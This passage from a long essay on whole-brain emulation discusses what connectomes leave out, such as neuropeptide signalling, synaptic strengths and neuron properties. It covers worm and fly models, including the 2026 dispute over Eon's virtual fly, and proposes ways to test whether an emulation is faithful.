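A search for other such cases found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in ordinary worms and reliably failed to respond in mutants. Their responses were about as fast as those of other pairs, so neuropeptides do more than slowly adjust a worm's general state. Neuropeptides can also reverse the apparent sign of a connection. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

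These measurements have limits. The researchers immobilised the worms, and the engineered strain moved slowly even when free, at 0.02 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Responses also varied between trials and between animals. Some of the mismatch may have come from wrong assumptions about timing in the simulation rather than from the wiring.

### A better fit with the same wiring

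*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* reports much more encouraging evidence for the value of the map. It describes a simple model in which each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of the other neurons' activity, plus noise. The weights can be nonzero only where the connectome has a synapse. The researchers fitted the weights to recordings of stimulated worms, then tested the model on animals left out of the fitting. The model predicted their responses 92% as well as was possible given how much the responses varied.

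That score is high relative to a ceiling that may be low. If responses in two groups of worms correlated at only 0.5, a model could reach 92% of that ceiling with a correlation of 0.46.

The same procedure did much worse with a shuffled connectome, so the real wiring clearly helped. It did so by reducing the number of unknowns. A network of 302 neurons has about 91,000 possible connections, counting each direction separately, but the worm has only about 2,300. The software can therefore use the map to set nearly 98% of the weights to zero. A shuffled map removes just as many unknowns, but it sets the weights of many real connections to zero.

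Allowing connections beyond the connectome did not improve the predictions. This seems to conflict with the evidence for neuropeptides, but both results could be right. Signals that pass through several neurons can explain many responses between cells that aren't directly connected. The fitted weights may also reflect some of the effects of peptides. For example, the software could give RID's weak synapses large weights and so reproduce responses that depend on peptides. Such a model would simulate those responses without emulating them, because it would predict them well in ordinary worms but wrongly predict that they survive in the mutants.

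### The connections without wires

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) presents a draft map of the worm's possible peptide signals. The researchers kept 92 pairings, counted by gene, from laboratory tests of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations. In each pairing, a low concentration of the peptide activated the receptor. They then used gene-activity data to identify which neurons make each peptide and receptor, and drew a connection wherever one neuron makes a peptide and another within range makes its receptor.

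They didn't know how far the signals travel, so they compared four possible rules. The strictest allowed signals only between neurons that touch. They rejected it because 21 of the 23 receptors they checked appeared on at least one neuron that touches no cell making the matching peptide. A looser rule, requiring only that the two neurons have fibres in the same bundle, gave 34% of all possible connections, compared with 2.5% for synapses.

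In the worm, 1,522 pairs of neurons have both a synaptic connection and a possible peptide connection. These pairs make up 5% of the peptide network but, by these figures, about two-thirds of the synaptic one. Most synaptically connected pairs may therefore also signal through peptides, which a synapse count leaves out. One pair of cell types, AVD and PQR, has 18 combinations of peptide and receptor. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but they exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system.

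The draft map probably overstates how many of these signals matter at any moment, because a neuron can make a receptor without ever receiving enough peptide to activate it. Randi and colleagues found only 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to rely on such signals alone, but their strict test would have missed many other pairs that use them, including pairs that also communicate through synapses.

The peptide network depends mainly on which cell types make which molecules, so a builder could get much of it from an atlas of gene activity for the species. But the atlas would not show how much peptide each neuron releases or what the peptide does to the receiving cell.

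Peptides carry signals in mammals as well as worms. According to Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, most if not all neurons in the mouse cortex make several peptides and several receptors for them. However, Randi and colleagues note that a larger brain may limit how fast and how far these signals travel by diffusion.

### What BAAIWorm adds and leaves out

BAAIWorm is probably the closest model to a complete simulated worm. Lei Ma's team published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The model connects a detailed simulation of part of the nervous system to a body in a simulated environment. The neurons drive the muscles, the muscles move the body, and the movement changes what the worm senses.

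*A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) uses the circuit to control a robot. The circuit has 136 neurons with realistic shapes and 14 families of ion channel, joined by 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 gap junctions. Those are its only connections apart from sensory inputs, so it has no separate pathway for peptide signals.

BAAIWorm also leaves out 166 of the worm's 302 neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) therefore describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, mainly sensing and movement, rather than a digital twin of the nervous system.

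The team first assembled the model's neurons and connections from published data. The result was "only structurally accurate" and lacked realistic activity, according to the passage of their paper reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025). They then had to optimise the model, because correct anatomy and detailed neurons were not enough to produce realistic activity, even for less than half of a worm's nervous system.

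### The quantities a map does not contain

Some of the information that BAAIWorm's builders had to add was about the neurons themselves. *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations* (Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz, 2013) notes that studies had consistently failed to find the classical sodium spikes of other animals in the worm's neurons. The integrate-and-fire neurons that worked fairly well in the fly would therefore be the wrong kind of cell for the worm, and a builder couldn't learn this from the wiring diagram.

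Gap junctions are also easy to overlook. They make up 41% of the connections between neurons in BAAIWorm, and a map of chemical synapses alone would omit them. In the worm, they often join matching left and right neurons. Randi and colleagues found that such pairs were eight times as likely to respond to each other as pairs chosen at random, though shared peptides may account for some of this.

Synapse strengths and neuron properties also trade off against one another. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that drives a stomach rhythm in lobsters and crabs, varying both the synapse strengths and the cell properties. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

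Many settings produce the same rhythm, so an emulation that only needs to reproduce the rhythm can use any of them. But it is hard to work out the settings from the rhythm, because two models can both match everything researchers have recorded and still behave differently in a new situation.

In the invented animal, the touch neuron T sends nine units to the motor neuron M, and an inhibitory neuron subtracts three during meals. M's threshold could be seven, eight or nine units. In each case the animal jumps when touched, except during a meal, when M receives six units. But a light touch delivers only 7.2 units, so the animal with a threshold of seven jumps and the others don't, even though all three have identical wiring. One recording of the response to a light touch would rule out either the threshold of seven or the other two.

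Neuromodulators can change how a circuit works without changing its wiring. Randi and colleagues describe a circuit as a menu of possible connections, some of which neuromodulation and plasticity select or strengthen. A static map shows the possible connections but not which ones are currently selected, and the worm can change that selection quickly. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that worms can learn within a one-minute trial, so even a map of measured effects, averaged over many trials, misses how behaviour changes from moment to moment.

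Slightly wrong rules for changing synapses can eventually spoil an emulation that started with a perfect wiring diagram, because the errors can accumulate as it learns. The error from a missing synapse does not usually grow by itself. Suppose each pairing of an odour with a blow strengthens a synapse by 10% in the animal but by 11% in the model. After one pairing, the difference is less than 1%. After 50 pairings, the model's synapse is 57% too strong. Real synapses have limits and mechanisms that restrain such growth, but a builder has to get those right as well.

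### How far a few recordings go

A project can estimate many of these missing quantities by recording living neurons, but it can rarely record every neuron. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many neurons it needs to record.

The researchers used one artificial network, the teacher, as a stand-in for a brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's connectome but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then compared the activity of the remaining neurons in the two networks.

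With recordings from only a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others well above chance, but it failed without the connectome. The number of recordings required depended not on the number of neurons but on the dimensionality of their activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is almost entirely a mixture of five patterns, recording most of those neurons would be redundant. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record.

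If this holds in real brains, larger brains won't necessarily need proportionally more recordings. But the teachers were artificial networks, although two had wiring from real fly circuits, one for movement in the larva and one for the adult's sense of direction. The student also knew the teachers' wiring. Real neurons have peptides and learning rules that the student's equations might not include. Nobody knows the dimensionality of a whole mammalian brain's activity across everything the animal can do, and recording a few minutes of one task would probably underestimate it.

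*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a related method for living flies. Researchers would stimulate neurons at random with light and estimate how strongly each affects the others, using the connectome as a starting assumption about which effects are likely. In simulations, using the connectome this way made the estimates much more efficient.

### Can builders copy a brain they don't understand?

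Steven Byrnes, whose division of the brain into learning and innate regions appeared earlier, argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that an emulation project will have to work out what the brain's circuits do. He associates the opposite view with Dalrymple and the economist Robin Hanson, but says he may have misunderstood them.

Hanson, who holds the opposite view, thinks builders can emulate a brain without understanding how its cells together produce thought. But he doesn't claim that a connectome and some generic model neurons are enough. In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he expects researchers to learn "in great detail" how individual brain cells encode, transform and transmit signals, and he allows up to a millennium for it. He also assumes scans detailed enough to read the state of each cell.

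Hanson's main argument is that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical variables that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else in the cell. He points to artificial ears and eyes, which work without copying every detail of the originals. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an artificial ear sends its signals to a living brain that can adapt to them, while an emulation replaces the whole brain. He also expects most signals to be spikes. Neuropeptides add to the variables that a builder has to measure, but they don't refute his argument.

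The cruder claim, about generic neurons, has had a roughly fair test. The fly model, with a single fitted constant, predicted feeding responses well, whereas the worm simulation, with standard assumptions, predicted the sizes of responses very badly. But the fly researchers had an easier question. They mostly asked whether a strong signal would reach a particular motor neuron, while the worm researchers asked how strongly each neuron would affect every other. Generic neurons may therefore be adequate for tracing a strong signal through a circuit, which is much less than a faithful copy would have to do.

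Several of Byrnes's eight examples concern mechanisms that a standard neuron model lacks. While young animals suckle, the mother's oxytocin neurons fire in synchronised bursts every few minutes, although neither synapses nor gap junctions link them. Researchers took decades to build a model that reproduces this from the cells' properties. The thalamus contains three-part synapses in which a dendrite sends a signal instead of receiving one. Many receptors, including those for peptides, start chains of reactions that can alter almost anything about a cell, on almost any timescale.

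Other examples involve slow changes. An animal learns to avoid a new food if it feels sick a few hours after tasting it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Molecular processes in certain neurons, lasting three to eight hours, seem to explain the timing. Researchers who tested these neurons for only a few seconds would struggle to make sense of their behaviour. Byrnes also cites astrocytes, cells whose gene activity follows a daily rhythm and influences behaviour, and evidence that neurons store some information in their nuclei.

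Byrnes's remaining examples are *C. elegans* and the lobster's stomach circuit. The lobster circuit has about 30 neurons and a known connectome. Decades of work have not fully explained it, according to a book that Byrnes quotes but hasn't checked.

Most of these cases show that builders need to measure more, not that they need to understand what they measure. Recording neurons for hours would reveal the slow processes even if nobody knew what they were for. The fitted worm model also predicted most of the reproducible responses without any theory of the worm's circuits, though only in short experiments.

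Byrnes makes a better argument about what to do when a model fails. Modelers who know that the oxytocin neurons exist to release a pulse every few minutes can write that pulse into the model and skip the mechanism. Otherwise, when the model doesn't match the data, they can't tell which part is wrong or whether the error matters.

He also argues that understanding the brain may take no more work than characterising its parts. The genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so he thinks the brain can have at most a few thousand distinct functional components, and there may be about as many odd kinds of cell and synapse. But the genome limits the number of cell kinds too, so this argument doesn't favour either approach.

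Both sides would start with a human connectome. Byrnes wants as much accompanying data as possible, and expects that reverse engineering would then reveal which essential measurements were missing.

### Could activity replace wiring altogether?

*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) proposes emulating a brain without knowing its wiring or explaining how it works. Researchers would train a machine-learning model on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour until it could predict both. Mitelut argues that, with enough data, the model could become indistinguishable from the animal, perhaps even in its conscious experience.

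The central conjecture is that behaviour and experience depend on the pattern of activity, not on the pathway that produced it. As evidence, Mitelut cites patients who feel emotions, see images or have an urge to act when surgeons electrically stimulate their brains. The stimulation is crude and bypasses the usual causes, yet it produces recognisable experiences.

These cases show that the brain can enter a state by an unusual route, but they don't show that the wiring is dispensable, because the electricity enters an intact brain whose own connections determine what happens next.

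Mitelut also estimates the data required. Recording 128 sites in each of 15 rodents, 1,000 times a second for two years, would give about 100 trillion measurements, similar to an estimate of the training data for the language model GPT-4. However, measurements taken a thousandth of a second apart are often nearly the same, so they contain much less information than 100 trillion independent measurements would. A mouse brain has roughly 100 million neurons, so each site would also have to represent nearly 800,000 of them. Mitelut expects finer recordings to give better models, but does not show that any practical recording is fine enough.

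A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a less extreme version. Researchers would train a network to make a simulated mouse behave exactly like the real one, then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. This version would use the brain's structure, but only as a clue to those settings.

Some evidence supports relying on activity. The responses that Randi and colleagues measured in worms predicted which neurons are active together without stimulation better than either the synapse counts or the simulation based on those counts. But they got those measurements by stimulating neurons one by one in over a hundred animals, not by passively watching the neurons.

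Passive recordings are a weaker basis, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that they are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* gives an example with two simulated brain areas, A and B. In one reference circuit, B had no connections back to A, so switching B off should not have changed how often the circuit succeeded at its task. But when the researchers switched off B in a generic network reconstructed from that circuit, the network succeeded on every trial. Networks with more biological constraints came closer to the correct result. A model can therefore reproduce a brain's recorded activity and still be wrong about what causes what.

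### When better wiring stops helping

If other errors are much larger than the wiring errors, correcting the wiring helps very little. Suppose that wiring errors change a neuron's response by a typical 10%, while errors in synaptic strengths and cell properties change it by 50%. If the two are independent, the typical combined error is √(10² + 50²), or 51%. Perfect wiring would reduce it only to 50%, while halving the other errors would reduce it to 27%. But if the other errors fell to 5%, the combined error would be 11%, and perfect wiring would then reduce it to 5%.

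This calculation treats every wiring mistake as a modest disturbance, so it doesn't apply to a mistake like losing one of the three neurons essential to the simulated walking circuit.

Recordings can compensate for some wiring errors but not others. Suppose the map of the invented animal lacks two of the nine synapses from T to M, so the model never jumps. A recording shows that M fires after a touch, and the builder can strengthen the remaining seven synapses until M fires in the model too. Now suppose the map instead lacks the inhibitory neuron's link to M. M's only input then comes from T, and that input is the same during meals as at other times. No choice of strengths can make the model jump at one time and stay put at the other, so although the recordings reveal the error, the builder has to add a connection to fix it.

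A false connection can hide the problem. If the same faulty map also contains a false link to M from F, the neuron that fires during meals, and the fitting software makes this link inhibitory, the model behaves correctly. Silencing the inhibitory neuron would reveal the mistake, because the real animal would start jumping during meals and the model would not.

Fitted models support the same conclusion. Worm models with shuffled wiring did badly even after fitting, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student network failed without a connectome. Recordings can therefore make up for a limited number of wiring errors, but they cannot replace a reasonably good map. How many errors they can make up for is still unknown.

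Small animals offer the best test of whether an exact wiring diagram would be enough. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that a model of the whole worm would require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated in many animals. Recordings are much harder to get in mammals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but no method yet captures every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. They expect single-cell recordings in large brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future, even as connectomes of those brains become feasible.

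The builders of a human emulation would therefore have to infer most connection strengths and cell properties from the preserved tissue, with the help of molecular labels that most current connectomes lack. Until researchers can do that, a more exact human wiring diagram would improve an emulation only slightly. Once they can, wiring errors will matter more in a human emulation than in a worm emulation, because the builders will have few recordings to help them detect or offset the errors.

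## How could one test whether an emulation is accurate enough?

Whether a builder notices a wiring error depends on how closely they test the model. In the invented animal, the touch neuron T makes nine synapses on the motor neuron M, each adding one unit of input. M fires at eight units, and inhibition subtracts three during meals. If the builder checks only that the model jumps when touched, eight or more synapses will pass. Checking that it stays put when touched during a meal rules out eleven or more. A light touch, with 0.8 of the usual effect, doesn't make the real animal jump but does make a model with ten synapses jump, so adding that test leaves only eight and nine. If the builder also compares M's total input with a recording from the animal, only a model with nine synapses will pass.

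For the same animal and the same map, the permitted error ranges from no upper limit to zero, depending on the test. A claim that an emulation can tolerate 5% of its synapses being missing therefore means little unless it specifies which test the emulation would still pass. Several virtual flies in 2026 showed that the most natural test, whether the model behaves like the animal, proves little.

### Eon's virtual fly

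In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. In the launch text, reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the company promised "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, soon wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

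Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published a few days later, explained that other researchers had already built nearly all of the parts. The brain was the integrate-and-fire model by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu worked on the project. The visual system was the trained model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints built from an X-ray scan. Eon's contribution was to connect these parts in a loop.

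Each cycle of the loop begins with an event in the virtual world. When a leg touches sugar, for example, the software activates the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software then translates the activity of a few chosen neurons into commands such as "turn left". The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

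Most of the chosen neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. One type, oDN1, sets the forward speed. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and another group triggers antenna cleaning. For feeding, the software reads the proboscis motor neuron MN9. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord help turn their signals into coordinated steps. Eon's fly has no nerve cord. Instead, controllers already trained to imitate real flies move its legs.

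The connectome therefore influenced which behaviour the fly performed and when, but not how it moved. Eon Systems acknowledged that its engineers decided by hand, and somewhat arbitrarily, how to translate neural activity into commands. It also called the visual system's activity "decorative" because this activity had little effect on what the fly did.

A later study suggests how much the controllers contributed. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) connected the motor neurons of two connectomes that include the nerve cord, one female and one male, to simulated muscles. The models extended the proboscis towards sugar and resisted a push on a leg. But they never held the body upright, and the fly tipped over when all six legs were on the ground. Muñoz Arias, too, had to add an engineered controller to make it walk. The models also lacked measured synaptic strengths and most gap junctions,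 so the wiring maps aren't necessarily the cause of these failures.

### The dispute over the word "uploaded"

In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston argued that the video could not show whether the connectome was doing anything useful. A script with three rules would produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

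Andregg replied in an interview with The Verge that he doesn't "think of uploading as a binary concept" and that it has different levels. Zeleznikow-Johnston answered that, on this view, the brain model by Shiu and colleagues was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Andregg's reply also doesn't address the objection about the script. If uploading comes in degrees, we need a way to measure them, and this video can't even be used to distinguish a brain model from three lines of code.

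Eon was much more careful in its technical account than in its announcement. It wrote that nobody should yet take the results as "a proof that structure alone is sufficient" to recover all of a fly's behaviour, and that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations.

The announcement also credited the brain model with 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour. *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, reports that this number does not appear in the paper by Shiu and colleagues. It may come from their feeding screen, in which the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types, but most of the correct answers were "no". The newspaper had found no peer-reviewed paper on the link between brain and body by mid-October.

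Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that a body that can already balance and walk will turn a noisy or badly timed command into a normal step, so it can hide mistakes in the brain model, including wiring errors. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants emulations to be scored on how closely they match the animal rather than on whether they reach the food.

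### One song on Beat Saber

More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of the male fly connectome, with videos of virtual flies playing Doom, working in Minecraft, controlling a robot and playing Beat Saber, a virtual-reality rhythm game. Mineault (2026) examined the projects whose source code he could find and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement.

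The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one song and couldn't generalise to others. It made little use of what it saw. Testing it on a second song would have shown this immediately, but a better video of the first song would not have. Other projects trained a very flexible controller on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome model itself. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in those cases.

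### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a trained controller can do. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they posted the first version in response to Eon's announcement, about two weeks after it. The journal eLife published the paper as a reviewed preprint in August.

In one experiment, researchers fed signals from a simulated fly's body into a network wired like the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. An artificial network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The researchers kept the worm's wiring fixed and trained only the artificial network, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the recorded movements of real flies.

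The chimera walked like a fly, but Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless" and conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour faithfully without being faithful to the biology. Lifelike movement doesn't even require a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial network trained to mimic real flies.

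The chimera is an extreme case, since nearly all of its wiring is wrong for a fly. It shows that when a trained component connects the brain model to the body, the body can walk realistically however wrong the wiring is. It doesn't show that every model of this kind is wrong.

In the public reviews of *The digital sphinx*, the reviewers agreed with the basic claim but wanted more evidence. One asked for the obvious controls, replacing the worm's connectome with a shuffled one or a random network. Brunton and colleagues had asserted that a random network would do equally well, but they hadn't tried one. Two reviewers noted that walking may be an unusually easy case, because worms also move rhythmically and the trained network may have exploited a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. Steering by sight might be harder to produce with the wrong wiring. The worm's neurons did fire in time with the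 steps, but that doesn't show that the rhythm came from the wiring, since the moving legs were sending them a rhythmic signal.

One reviewer also asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't built it to be meaningless. If it had contained a fly's connectome with serious errors, it would have walked just as well, and nobody would have had a reason to doubt it.

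### A fly that finds food for the wrong reason

One way to test an emulation is to scramble its wiring. If the model behaves equally well afterwards, its behaviour is no evidence that the original map is accurate. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used this control on a simulated fly that searches for the source of a smell. They built its brain and nerve cord from a female fly's connectome, using settings that Shiu and colleagues had published, without training any part of the model.

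Their fly reached 30.25 of 32 odour sources on average. When the wiring was scrambled so that each neuron kept its number of connections but changed partners, the fly reached 5.8. A random walk at the same speed reached 2.2. When the researchers replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated start, without sensory feedback, the fly reached almost none of the sources. The model had passed a control that had not been run on Eon's fly or the worm-fly chimera.

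The researchers then examined the model's neural activity. In a real fly, a smell activates 5–10% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells. In the model, it activated 68%, and once the network was running, about two-thirds of the cells kept firing with no smell at all. The cells that responded most strongly were nearly the same for two unrelated smells, so although the simulated fly could find a smell, it could hardly tell one from another.

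A test of learning exposed the same fault. The researchers added a punishment signal that weakens the synapses through which active Kenyon cells promote approach. Before training, every fly reached the odour source. None of 20 reached it after six episodes of smell and punishment together, but none of 20 reached it after punishment without the smell either, so the flies had not learned to link the two. The Kenyon cells were firing even without the smell, so punishment alone weakened their synapses.

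Much of the trouble came from one class of synapse in the antennal lobe, where the fly first processes smells. In real flies, the cells that form these synapses excite their targets largely through gap junctions, but the model treated their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation. Reducing those synapses to 15% of their strength brought the typical share of active Kenyon cells down to about 7%. With that change, all 20 flies still approached the smell after punishment alone, and they avoided it only after the smell and punishment were paired. The researchers had chosen 15% to match the measured activity, so the model didn't predict the 7%. They hadn't tuned it to learn correctly, so the learning result is much better evidence that the model is accurate.

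The navigation was also a weaker achievement than it looked. A hand-written rule compares the smell on the fly's left and right and turns the fly accordingly. The connectome sets the size and direction of the turn through one number, the balance between mushroom-body outputs that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. When Muñoz Arias rebuilt the model and switched off the rule, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the number fixed by hand, the fly reached 23.5 sources with intact wiring, 22.9 with scrambled wiring, and 24.8 without a working mushroom body. The original scrambled fly had failed only because its number was too small.

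The rebuild was not exact. Its intact fly reached 22.8 sources before the number was fixed, short of 30.25, and missed the standard Muñoz Arias had set in advance. But Minnick and colleagues had found a similar result in a smaller arena, where fixing the number raised the scrambled fly's score from 0.1 to 2.55 of three sources. They accept that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn. Scrambling the wiring can test only the part of a behaviour that the wiring controls.

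Scrambling by degrees is more informative because it measures how exact the wiring must be for a given function. When Muñoz Arias shuffled partners only within each cell type, sugar still activated the proboscis motor neuron. When he kept every connection but shuffled the synapse counts, the response almost vanished. The reflex that resists a push on a leg weakened in most versions of the model even when partners changed only within a cell type, so a builder who tested feeding alone would wrongly conclude that individual partners don't matter. However, Muñoz Arias tried only five or ten scrambled networks per level. With five, the real network's result would fall outside the range of the scrambled results by chance one time in three.

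### Ranking the tests

The table orders the tests by how much a pass says about the model's internal workings and about the particular animal it copies.

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | How a wrong model could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelike behaviour | A total breakdown | The body or a trained controller does the work |
| Behaviour that disappears with scrambled wiring | That the wiring is irrelevant | The wiring supplies only one crude signal |
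| Neural activity that the builders did not use for fitting | Good behaviour from abnormal activity | The activity is right but its causes are wrong |
| Responses to stimulation and lesions | Wrong causes, at least in the circuits tested | The model is a generic brain of the species |
| Behaviour that the scanned animal had learned | A generic brain | Unrelated functions are wrong |

For the activity test, a project records an animal's activity, fits the model to some of the data and predicts the rest. A test on a few held-back minutes of the same activity is too easy, since the model can pass by continuing a familiar pattern, as the Beat Saber fly did. Holding back whole kinds of stimulus or behaviour makes a better test. Carboncopies Foundation also wants to know whether the model has the internal compass of a real fly, and whether its activity is right when the fly isn't performing a task.

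As with the fitted worm model, the pass mark should depend on how well real animals match one another. If the responses of two flies typically correlate at 0.7, a model whose responses correlate with each fly's at 0.7 matches them about as well as another fly would. A copy of one particular fly should match that fly better than other flies do.

Stimulating or lesioning neurons in an emulation tests whether they have the same effects as in a real brain. Minnick and colleagues stimulated 15 pathways whose function in real flies is known, and wrote down what would count as success before each test. Seven passed. In one failure, neurons that detect an approaching object activated the giant fibre, which triggers a fly's escape jump, but the giant fibre couldn't activate the jump muscle's motor neuron. In a real fly, a gap junction helps to link the two, but the wiring map doesn't include it. Adding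 the junction by hand repaired the pathway.

A criterion written down in advance can still be a bad one. The steering neuron DNa02 met its criterion because stimulating it on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side. But in the simulated body, this extra drive turns the fly away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

A lesion test compares the effects of damage in the model with those of the same damage in animals. Removing the mushroom body from the simulated odour-seeking fly abolished its approach to smells, because the model's steering rule uses only the mushroom body's output. A real fly might still approach some smells after the same damage, since the lesion spared the lateral horn, the likely source of its innate responses to them. The model may therefore have failed a lesion test, although the removal was not set up as one.

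The most demanding test uses what the animal learned before the scan. Suppose researchers train ten flies, tossing a coin for each to decide which of two smells it will learn to avoid, and confirm that each has learned. They scan the flies, and builders who don't know the coin tosses make ten emulations. If every emulation avoids the correct smell, luck is an unlikely explanation, since guessing would achieve this once in 1,024 attempts. A species template can't pass, because it would avoid the same smell every time. Nor can a model that takes its synaptic strengths from synapse counts alone, unless learning changed the counts. (Decoding a memory directly from the map would be a related test.)

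A model could pass this test and still be unable to fly, so the test doesn't replace the others. A project that aims only to emulate a working brain of the species doesn't need this test and should instead check that the model can learn something new.

### Fidelity as a set of scores

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose a battery of many tests. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation corresponds to the original person across the whole battery.

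Some tests examine the network: how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, how strongly the activity of different cells is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others are standard psychological tests of memory, language, planning and motor skill, along with questions about the person's own past. The emulation should match the original person's scores, so a faithful emulation of someone with dyslexia should also be dyslexic.

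Builders can then use the battery to make design decisions. More detailed neurons, more careful tracing and finer time steps all cost money, and nobody can tell in advance which improves the emulation most. Halving the time step, for instance, typically doubles the computation, but too long a step can make neurons fire together artificially. Builders can try several settings, score each one and choose the most accurate they can afford. They could also measure the tolerance for wiring errors by adding errors to the model until a score falls below its pass mark.

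Linssen and Koene admit that no standard battery of tests exists and that nobody knows which scores are good enough. They call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient". A single overall score would also be dangerous, because an emulation that matched the original perfectly on 49 tests but could not swallow would average 98%. Each vital function needs its own pass mark, and so does each kind of stimulus, because strong signals hide damage so well in the fly model.

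Scanning usually requires a dead, preserved brain, so researchers have to test a person while they are alive if they want to compare the emulation with the original. They should preferably test the person several times to learn how much the scores vary from day to day. The psychological tests are feasible now, but recording the activity of most of a living person's neurons is not. The stronger tests would therefore have to be done mainly in animals, and a human project would have to assume that a method validated in animals also works for people.

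Builders who know the tests in advance can tune their model to pass them, so an outside group should keep some of the tests secret until the model is finished.

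## Does copying a particular individual need more precise wiring?

A young male zebra finch develops his own song and sings it for the rest of his life. Suppose a project scans ten finches and combines the maps into a template of the species. The template can include the brain regions that control singing, their cell types and the usual connections between those types, because all ten birds share these, but it can't include the song of an eleventh bird. Averaging the ten birds' synaptic strengths wouldn't produce a typical song either, just as averaging ten sentences letter by letter wouldn't produce a typical sentence.

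A builder who wants any working finch can therefore repair a gap in a scan with typical wiring from the template, but a builder copying a particular finch can do this only where finches are alike. If the missing wiring stored part of that finch's song, the template can't replace it.

The same thing happens in the invented animal after it learns that an odour comes before a blow. Learning doubles the strength of the odour neuron's four synapses, which then supply exactly the eight units that the motor neuron M needs to fire. If the map lacks one of these synapses, the odour supplies only six units and no longer makes M fire, so the copy has lost the learned response. A template would restore the missing synapse at its standard strength of one unit, but the total of seven would still be too low.

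A template can supply the wiring that members of a species share, including some that is learned. Almost every sighted adult has learned to recognise objects, so a template made from adults would contain some of the wiring that this learning produces. A template would not contain connections that differ by chance between animals, such as the inputs to a fly's Kenyon cells. Copying an individual needs extra precision mainly in the wiring that differs between individuals, and how much depends on how brains store memories.

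### Where neuroscientists think memories are

In 2016, *What is memory?*, a set of essays by Mu-ming Poo and other neuroscientists, included the claim that there was "a clear consensus" that memories reside in specific groups of synapses. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) tested this claim with a survey. In late 2024 they emailed researchers who had published on engrams (the physical traces of memories) and people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a computational and systems neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, 33 from the engram researchers and 279 from the COSYNE group, and 230 people answered every mandatory question.

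About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) had already concluded that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive proof was still missing.

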